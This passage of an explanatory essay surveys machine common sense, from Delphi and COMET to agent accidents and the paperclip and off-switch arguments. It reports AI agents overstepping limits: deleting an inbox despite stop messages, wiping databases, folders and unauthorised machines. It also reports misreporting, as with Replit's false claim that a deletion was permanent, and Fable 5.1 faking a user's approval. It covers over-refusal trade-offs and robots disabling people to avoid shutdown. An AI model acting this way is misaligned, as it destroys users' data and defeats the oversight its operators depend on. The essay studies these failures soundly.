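The small student model did better than its teacher, which supports Choi's view that the quality of data matters as well as its quantity. The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller, but that is true only relative to the largest version of GPT-3, which wrote the events. A smaller version wrote the answers because the largest was too expensive, and the student's 87.5% is apparently being compared with that smaller version's 73.3%.

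The method also doesn't replace scale, because somebody has to build the large model first. When the team tried two smaller teachers, people accepted about 72% of their statements, 6 points below the rate for GPT-3's. The critic only filters the teacher's statements, so it can't add true ones that the teacher never writes. The experiment covered only the causes and effects of everyday events, and West's team left physical common sense for later work.

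### Delphi and the judgement of right and wrong

Choi's group applied the same approach to norms. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a model that takes a description of an everyday act and outputs a short judgement such as "it's rude". The group started from UNICORN, the 11-billion-parameter model that did well on HellaSwag, and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgements. Delphi's judgements could change with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

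On examples held back from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the human label 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt. The comparison favours Delphi, which had learned from many examples of how these workers used these labels.

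The public found the weak points quickly, in a demonstration that received more than four million queries. Delphi thought that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from it. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms and conditions. "Becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable, as Nautilus reports in *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*

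Some of these errors come from the data. The journal version describes the workers as mainly educated, white and American. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. It got 1.3% wrong overall, but about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Extra training on corrected answers to the public's questions nearly halved the overall error rate, to 0.7%.

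Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the project itself and argue that such a model is unsafe "at any accuracy". They write that at best it reproduces the average opinion of one population at one time, whereas people work out ethics through debate and often by dissenting from the majority. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think, because a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling the user what not to do, and nobody can hold the system responsible for its answer. They also object that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds, such as the judgement that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which doesn't mean it is immoral.

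In the 2025 version, Jiang's team replies with a partial concession. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, say that releasing those judgements does not mean endorsing them, and state that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also defend learning from many people's judgements, arguing that researchers who write general principles have to rely more on their own values. The philosopher John Rawls proposed something similar in 1951 and later added that principles of justice should correct popular prejudice. The team accepts this point and cites research that finds some moral agreement across societies.

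This answers the worry about prejudice better than the worry about verdicts. An output such as "eight in ten of these raters would call this wrong" would be a prediction and would show when people disagree. The output "It's wrong" leaves out both the raters and any disagreement among them, even if the accompanying paper describes them.

### Joining language models to explicit reasoning

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two traditions, since language models are fluent and broad while Cyc can justify its answers. They suggested five ways to do it:

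- Cyc could check a language model's claims and reject false ones.
- It could generate billions of obvious statements as training text, such as that people believe cats can breathe, which hardly anyone writes.
- The language model could translate English into logic and so add to Cyc's rules.
- Cyc could work out new consequences of what a user and a chatbot have said.
- It could look for a chain of reasons that supports a model's answer.

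These proposals came without results, apart from one trial of translation that went badly. GPT-3 had to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and its translation made the date, rather than the person, do the touching. Newer models are probably much better translators, but the example shows that a hybrid can fail at the translation step.

Others have built working hybrids. *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) describes a system that queries COMET for what has to happen before an action, such as pouring coffee before drinking it, and combines the answers with logical rules. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, use a language model mainly as a translator. A compact open-source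 program called s(CASP) does the reasoning, working backwards from the question to the facts it needs. It handles exceptions directly, for example with a rule that a bird flies unless it is marked as abnormal, as penguins are. Applications include chatbots and a planner for chores in a simulated home.

In principle, this design suits the car wash question. A rule that an object must be at the place where it is washed would require the car for a wash but not for a gift card, so the system would pass both halves of a paired test. But someone has to have written the rule, and the language model has to translate the question properly. If it passes on only a person, a destination and a distance of 50 metres, the reasoner has no information about the car. The salient cue can therefore still cause the error during translation.

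The clearest measured result comes from a hybrid version of Delphi in the 2025 paper. It breaks a situation into parts, uses COMET to infer likely consequences, and applies ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the judgements that fit together best. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the greater good as positive and the genocide as negative. The rule against killing also gave a negative rating, and the final judgement was negative. The hybrid did slightly better than Delphi (3.7%) on hostile questions from the public, where mistakes are most embarrassing, and slightly worse (2.0%) on the Norm Bank.

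There appear to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 comparing a hybrid of this kind with a leading language model on the same everyday questions, such as those in CORE-100 or SimpleBench. The idea remains plausible but mostly untested against the systems it is supposed to improve on.

### Small models, curated data and varied values

Choi's recent work focuses more on training small models well than on listing everyday facts. TWIML AI Podcast's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026) covers several projects. One rewards a model during pretraining for thinking before it predicts the next token, a response to her complaint that people don't learn by predicting words. Another, Prismatic Synthesis, generates varied training problems and removes types that are already common. According to Morrison, she also worked on OpenThoughts, an open dataset for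 training smaller models.

This research is relevant to her argument about cost and access, but so far it provides little evidence about common sense. The problems in Prismatic Synthesis are mathematical, and a model that is good at mathematics may still be poor at everyday reasoning. One of DeepSeek's smaller models did well on a mathematics competition but almost always failed the puzzle about Alice's friends.

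Choi's work on values has moved away from Delphi's single answers. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), she describes pluralistic alignment, the idea that a question can have several acceptable answers instead of one "gold" answer. She argues that standard post-training narrows the range of a model's responses, and her group is looking for methods that preserve it. Pluralistic alignment would address part of Talat's criticism and the finding by Nguyen's team that models sound nearly certain where people are divided. It would not tell a system which action to take when it must choose one and people disagree.

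### Have these methods beaten scale?

Two smaller, specialized models each beat a large language model on one test at the time. The distilled model beat GPT-3 at writing ATOMIC-style statements, and Delphi beat GPT-4 on the Norm Bank. In both cases the winner had trained on the same kind of material as the test, and the large model had not, as far as anyone knows. The results are useful to someone who needs exactly that task done cheaply, but they are weak evidence of better common sense in general.

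HellaSwag is a fairer comparison because it was not the source of either method's statements. UNICORN had the advantage of training on curated commonsense data, including HellaSwag, but GPT-4 still outscored it within two years. General-purpose models may also have overtaken specialised ones on norms, given how well they did in the study by Strimling's team. Nobody appears to have rerun the Norm Bank or the ATOMIC comparison on the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether the specialised systems still lead on their own tests.

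The ideas behind these systems have done better than the systems themselves. In her talk, Choi compared the written examples and human ratings used to train the leading models of 2023 to textbooks and tutors. ATOMIC and the Norm Bank are the same kind of material. DeepSeek trained small models on text written by a larger one, much as West's team did. When developers keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, they are filtering text as West's team did with its critic. These similarities don't prove that the companies took the ideas from Choi, because distillation is older than her work and developers rarely publish enough to trace where a technique came from.

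The companies have not met her demand for openness. They keep most of the examples and ratings that shape the largest commercial models private, so outsiders can look for bad norms only by testing the finished models. With the Norm Bank, anyone can download the data, find a judgement they consider prejudiced and propose a correction.

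## How a commonsense error becomes harm

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash does little damage, because a person reads the answer and decides what to do. An agent acts on its own conclusions, so it can delete files, send messages or move a robot arm before anyone has looked at its reasoning.

### From an instruction to damage

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The person leaves out the limits, such as keeping files for current projects and files without a backup, so the agent has to work them out. If it deletes the largest files that nobody has opened recently, it may delete the only copy of a wedding video, and the loss is permanent unless somebody can restore it. The person could have prevented this by stating the limit, the agent by inferring it or asking, and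 the software by keeping a copy.

People leave limits out because, as Gordon and Van Durme explained, speakers say only what they think the listener needs. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of tests for programming agents, compares these people to customers who never mention the features they take for granted in a product. Omitting limits does no harm when both sides share the same background knowledge, but when they don't, even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a requirement applies.

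An agent may also recognise an unstated requirement and skip it. *TestJack* gives two reasons. Developers often train programming agents with automatic tests, which give no credit for anything they don't check, and the software around an agent often instructs it to make as few changes as possible. So damage alone doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Side effects

Safety researchers described this problem before language models could act as agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The broken vase is a negative side effect, meaning damage to something the stated objective leaves out. They argue that the designer should have asked for something closer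 to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else a robot might damage, such as the walls or an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its original state, but this gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

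They also considered penalising a robot for entering situations where it could easily cause damage, such as taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A crude version of this penalty could reward the robot for destroying the vase now, because it could then no longer break it later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned part of the problem into a small computer test of whether an agent avoids changes it cannot reverse. The test has a pushable box and is modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban.

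These proposals measure how much an agent changes, but common sense includes knowing which changes matter. A robot that washes every dish in the kitchen changes a lot and does no harm, while one that throws away a passport changes very little but harms its owner.

A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) uses the case to argue that a system can pursue exactly what its owner wants and still cause damage because its knowledge is incomplete.

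The only information the robot of 2016 had about what people value was its reward, while a language model has learned from text that people care about vases, passports and backups. Its developers don't have to list all these things, but they must make sure that the model uses this knowledge when it acts, and the car wash question showed that it may not.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

An agent may make hundreds of decisions in a single job. If each decision has a probability p of causing damage, and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one damaging error in n decisions is:

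P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time and each error causes damage. If its errors are independent, the chance that it causes damage at least once in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Error rate per decision | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
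| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Low error rates are also hard to confirm. Suppose an agent has passed n tests without a failure. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, a tester can look for the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

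Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. Suppose one task in 1,000 always causes an error and the other 999 never do. An agent that repeats a single task 1,000 times will then fail either every time or never, so the chance of any failure is 0.1% instead of 63%. But 3,000 successful runs of one task count as only one test, because they provide no evidence about the other tasks. Real models' errors are somewhere between independent and fully determined by the task. On Tang's brainteasers, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed particular questions.

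Copies of a model share the same weights, so they can make the same mistakes. If an unusual situation leads one copy to delete the wrong folder, other copies may do the same to every customer who gets into that situation, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. One error can also lead to others within a job. An agent that has mistaken a folder of originals for temporary files may base every later decision on that mistake.

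The 3/n rule has another condition, that the tests resemble real use.

### Three incidents

Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the messages she sent over the next few minutes, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

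According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue. Her instruction disappeared in the process. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more trials on it would not have exposed the fault.

The main cause was therefore a lost instruction, but a human assistant who forgot the instruction would still hesitate to empty somebody's inbox without asking. It is unclear whether Yue's later messages reached the model while its commands were running. If they did, the model showed very poor judgement; otherwise, the software lacked a working stop button. In either case, the agent could do this damage because it had permission to delete emails, which it didn't need for making suggestions.

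In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent failed to follow this explicit instruction, and nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Missing common sense is a weak explanation, because the agent didn't have to infer the limit.

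The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores earlier versions of an app and its database. Replit recovered the data, according to a Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. A recovery feature is of limited use if the agent tells the owner that the damage is permanent and the owner believes it.

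Several users then reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while working in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. Sol gave a wrong or incomplete file path to a subagent (a second agent working for the first), and the subagent started deleting his home directory. Bruno Lemos lost data from a live database when Sol ran tests that cleared its tables. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac.

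OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that Sol had tried to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Sol full access, without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch.

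Deleting the wrong folder in this way is mostly a slip in carrying out a plan, which full access turned into a disaster. Starting an unrequested cleanup and running destructive tests on a live database are failures of judgement, because a competent colleague would know without being told not to do either.

The clearest commonsense error appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model. A user inside OpenAI had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. A person would know that permission to delete the first three machines didn't cover the others. Sol killed programs that were still running, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

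OpenAI attributes such behaviour to a mix of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". That assumption is particularly dangerous when limits are unstated, because nobody has explicitly prohibited the actions that would cross them.

### Testing what users leave unsaid

Incidents show how agents can fail, but not how often. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, at the data company Labelbox, measured a failure rate with 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each task has a simple request and requirements that the agent can discover by looking around.

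In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. After connecting the AirPods, the agent has to combine the left and right channels so that both people hear everything, centre the volume balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound settings change.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. The last column of the table covers 56 tasks in which a careless action could cause severe and irreversible harm.

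| Model | All tasks | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8% | 8.9% |

These figures exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary use. As with SaliTrap, the researchers rewrote tasks to make strong models fail, and they discarded any task that every model passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. The scoring is strict, since GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements in an average task. There is no human score for comparison. Many people would forget to combine the audio channels, so some tasks test familiarity with iPhones as much as common sense.

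Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which a model met some requirements but missed others that it could have discovered. The models often acted without checking the calendar or the current settings. They also switched on a main feature without the settings it depends on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. A model that knows a lot about phones could still make the first mistake, because it has to check this user's phone to find the missing fact.

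Newer models and extended thinking did not reliably help. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.1 and the standard GPT-5.2, and extended thinking raised scores by at most about 1.5 points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Destructive actions by newer models

Developers now test for accidental damage before they release a model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed a user's changes and data in the way of a programming task and checked whether the model overwrote them. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and the smallest, Luna, avoided overwriting them in 83% and 73% of runs, respectively. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 88%.

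OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test from September 2026, in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. The company ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user.

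| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than a model released two months earlier. OpenAI writes that it trains the model on "what common sense looks like in agentic environments", among other things. This is some evidence that developers can teach common sense directly, though the company also changed the pretraining data and does not separate the effects of the two changes.

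Astra may sometimes destroy things even though its measured rate was 0.0%. If OpenAI had run 500 relevant tests (an invented number), the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n rule. The tests were also harder than ordinary work, so the percentages in the table don't estimate how often users suffer damage.

Anthropic's results show a similar improvement. *Overview*, hugobowne's third-party summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases in one test, down from 25% two generations earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models. The company's internal monitoring caught it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases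 per million.

A lower error rate does not guarantee less damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's argument that a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, and that people have less reason to supervise a model that usually behaves well. If the error rate falls to a tenth while agents make ten times as many decisions, the expected number of errors stays the same.

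There is much less evidence on household robots. The experiments with V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA measured whether an arm moved an object to the right place, so they provide little evidence about what else the arm might knock over in a kitchen. The Florida robot vacuum incident is a single anecdote about a much simpler machine.

Systems that only give advice can also cause harm, particularly when users can't judge the answer. Most people who walked to a car wash on a chatbot's advice would notice the mistake when they arrived without the car, but a patient may not notice that a chatbot has overlooked something about a medicine. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure how well answers meet written criteria, not how often following the advice would injure somebody.

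### The cost of too much caution

OpenAI's overwrite test also scores whether an agent completes the task correctly without overwriting anything, because an agent that does nothing would avoid every overwrite. Sol managed this in 44% of runs, the same as GPT-5.5. In another 39%, it left the user's data alone but did not complete the task correctly, so its avoidance score of 83% mostly shows that it did no damage, not that it did the job well.

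The models in CORE-100 applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed ones that were present. An agent with the same tendency would refuse harmless requests or keep asking for permission. In its tests for GPT-5.6, OpenAI counts it as a fault when an agent asks for confirmation even though the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation.

Training a model to refuse more of the harmful requests it receives can make it refuse more of the harmless ones too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often. The filters around Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses, which the company accepts to get a wider safety margin.

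The trade-off is not fixed, however. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. A model can improve on both only by getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which the paired tests measure as selectivity.

Too much caution in an agent may make accidents more likely. A user asked to approve 50 trivial steps a day may start approving them without reading them, or may give the agent full access so that the requests stop.

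### Whether safeguards can replace common sense

Many engineers would instead conclude from the incidents that a model doesn't need to understand why a home folder matters if it can't delete the folder. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, argues that none of the reported Sol deletions happened to users who had kept Codex's sandbox or approval steps on. Codex can also detect dangerous commands and have a second model review risky actions.

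This is a good reply to the incidents above. Yue's agent needed permission only to read, and Lemkin's agent could have worked on a copy of the database. Replit later separated test and live databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. OpenAI responded to the Sol deletions by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards, The Decoder reports.

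Vaughan's observation doesn't prove that the safeguards always work, though. Sottiaux said only that the deletions were most common without them, and a few reports aren't enough to establish how the risk differs between settings.

In OpenAI's workplace tests, a better model reduced unintended harm more than a safeguard did, though the comparison is rough. The confirmation policy cut Sol's rate of unintended harm from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's rate was only 3.4% without the policy. The comparison covers only one kind of safeguard, and this kind is weak because the model has to read the policy and decide when it applies, whereas a sandbox restricts the model whatever it decides.

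Even a sandbox can't prevent every harmful mistake when the task requires a dangerous permission. An agent that clears out old files must be able to delete files. Its owner can confine it to one folder, but the agent still has to work out which drafts in that folder somebody needs.

Approval steps have a related weakness, because something has to decide which actions need approval. A fixed rule can catch every payment and delete command, but it is much harder to write one for another of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's examples, in which a user asks an agent to forward a project's emails to a new supplier and the thread contains internal comments about pricing. Sending an email is routine, and only someone who understands the relationship between the two companies would see the problem. In OpenAI's tests, the confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it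 and 4.5% with it.

The person giving approval also has to understand the request. Someone who sees a request to clean up machine 6 may not remember which machine holds a colleague's unsaved work. If the agent has misunderstood the situation, its description of its plan may contain the same mistake.

Backups let people undo many software errors, and they are probably the best protection against the accidents of 2025 and 2026. Kudish recovered his files from backups. But nobody can take back a leaked password or restore a broken vase, so backups offer less protection as agents handle more private information and more physical objects.

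Safeguards that block actions also don't prevent harmful omissions. Suppose a user asks a phone to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter point out that the user may still want emergency contacts to get through. An agent that silences every call uses only the permission it needs and does exactly what the user said. A sandbox would not stop it, and the user would have no reason to expect the agent to ask a question.

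Finally, a safeguard has to be outside the model's control. Anthropic describes a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by making up a quotation from the user. The model had evidently identified the approval requirement, so more common sense about what needs approval would not have helped. The check would have worked if it had accepted approval only from the user directly, through a channel the model could not write to.

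## Whether knowing human norms makes a system follow them

Choi argues that machines need common sense because they could do harm if they don't understand what people value. This is a different kind of failure from the invented approval. She illustrated her concern with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, but the machine in Bostrom's version understands people very well.

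### What the paperclip machine knows

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He argues that such a machine could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Well-meaning programmers could cause this by making a big mistake when designing its goals. The machine would then turn the Earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

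Bostrom also writes that a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than people do, insofar as those questions have right answers that reasoning can reach. People could ask it what they really meant by a request. If someone asked the paperclip machine whether humanity would approve of the factories, it could correctly answer no. It would still build them because its only goal is to make paperclips.

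A machine built to make paperclips would not change its goal just because it understood that the goal was a mistake. An agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them. If becoming kind would cut the machine's output from a trillion paperclips to a million, it would reject the change. The same reasoning applies to good goals, since a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal. People may not have one, and it is unclear whether language models do.

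In her talk, Choi said that the AI killed people because it lacked "the basic human understanding about human values". She added that a rule against killing humans would not be enough, because the AI might kill all the trees, and nobody could list everything else it obviously shouldn't do, such as stealing, lying and spreading fake news.

Her point about lists holds whether the machine is ignorant or indifferent. A new rule fills one gap in an ignorant machine's knowledge, while an indifferent machine will look for a method the rule doesn't cover. But more everyday knowledge would help only the ignorant machine, because the indifferent one already has it.

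Popular retellings of the paperclip maximizer make it easy to confuse knowing human norms with following them, because they often begin with someone asking a machine for paperclips, as if the request only needed better wording. *The Flaw in the Paperclip Maximizer Thought Experiment* objects that the hard part is giving a machine the right values, however precisely the request is worded. It also claims that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips without causing a massacre. That goes too far, since agents already carry out many small requests without disaster. The argument has to be about what could happen with far more capable systems.

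### A wish machine that understands nothing

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had explored the difficulty of stating a goal in a story about a machine with no mind at all. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user assigns each possible outcome a probability that time will reset if it happens. Outcomes with a low reset probability therefore become more likely:

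final probability of x ∝ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

P(x) is the initial probability of outcome x, and r(x) is its reset probability. If a fair coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

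For example, suppose firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her 50 metres away, and an explosion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 200 metres. The user's settings keep one in a million of the futures in which she ends up 50 metres away, and one in a thousand of those in which she ends up 200 metres away. The rescue then has a weight of 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸, and the explosion 0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷. The explosion was a hundred times less likely than the rescue at first, but is now ten times as likely.

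The user could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. He also cares about her health and her state of mind, and to some extent about the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can foresee which values will matter for judging a plan that nobody has thought of.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and that this complexity matters for what a superintelligence has to *want*, not for what it can predict or understand. Readers can easily take the essay as a prediction that AI will be bad at understanding people, but he rejects that reading.

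His colleague Rob Bensinger made the distinction explicit in an essay whose title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. Bensinger argues that programmers have to write a system's goals while their own understanding of human values is imperfect. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he writes that this imperfect understanding keeps causing the system's actions long after the system has come to understand human values fully.

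An instruction to adopt better values once the system is clever enough is open to the same problem. Programmers must specify how the system will recognise better values, and any error in that specification becomes part of the goal.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies the distinction to a machine that has the goal of making people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine understands people's protests and accepts that its programmers now regret the goal, but it doesn't change its behaviour because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

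### Would a clever machine see what people meant?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI wreaking havoc through elementary misunderstandings are self-refuting, because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to make such mistakes. He counts interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, along with choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

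This is a strong objection to a story about misunderstanding, and it counts against Choi's reading of the thought experiment. But it doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which misunderstands nothing. Earlier in the same essay, Pinker argues that clever machines need not want to dominate people: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want to help people either. Intelligence may let a system balance conflicting goals well, but it will give weight to human welfare only if that is one of its goals.

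Melanie Mitchell's objection is close to Pinker's. In her 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she complains that most discussions involve a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task and still "lacks humanlike common sense". She also doubts that a system could become superintelligent without goals or values of its own, while waiting for people to insert them. Language models are some evidence for this second point, because they learn patterns of human judgement during pretraining, before their developers choose which behaviour to reinforce. But they also learn how people lie and steal, so what they learn does not by itself determine how they will act.

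LeCun makes a different argument, about the designers. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and there is a 5% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot would score 0.95 points on average if it left the person alone, and 1 point if it disabled them first. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the person, even if it knows that nobody wants this, because people's wishes are not part of the score.

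LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. In the coffee example, subtracting ten points for harming someone makes the attack worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot accepts the risk of being switched off. LeCun also expected designers to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, as an example. Russell argued that the Facebook example supported his own side, because capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users and had to correct it afterwards.

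The exchange leaves open whether designers will notice their mistakes in time. But LeCun doesn't assume that a machine will behave well because it understands people. In an interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), he proposes hard-wiring guardrails so that a system cannot produce outputs that violate them, and he compares designing these guardrails to writing laws. They would supply motivation, or at least limits, separately from knowledge.

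### What language models changed

GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what users meant. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Bensinger worked, more optimistic. His argument separates three achievements:

- A system understands human values, in the sense that it can predict people's judgements.
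- Developers have a usable function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would.
- A system works to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett's claim is about the second. He agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to manage the first, and he does not say that GPT-4 achieved the third. A system could understand what people value but lie about it or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gives its ratings when asked, so developers could in principle use it as the rating function. He thought that MIRI had presented getting such a function as a hard problem in its own right. His evidence includes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when ordered to fill a cauldron.

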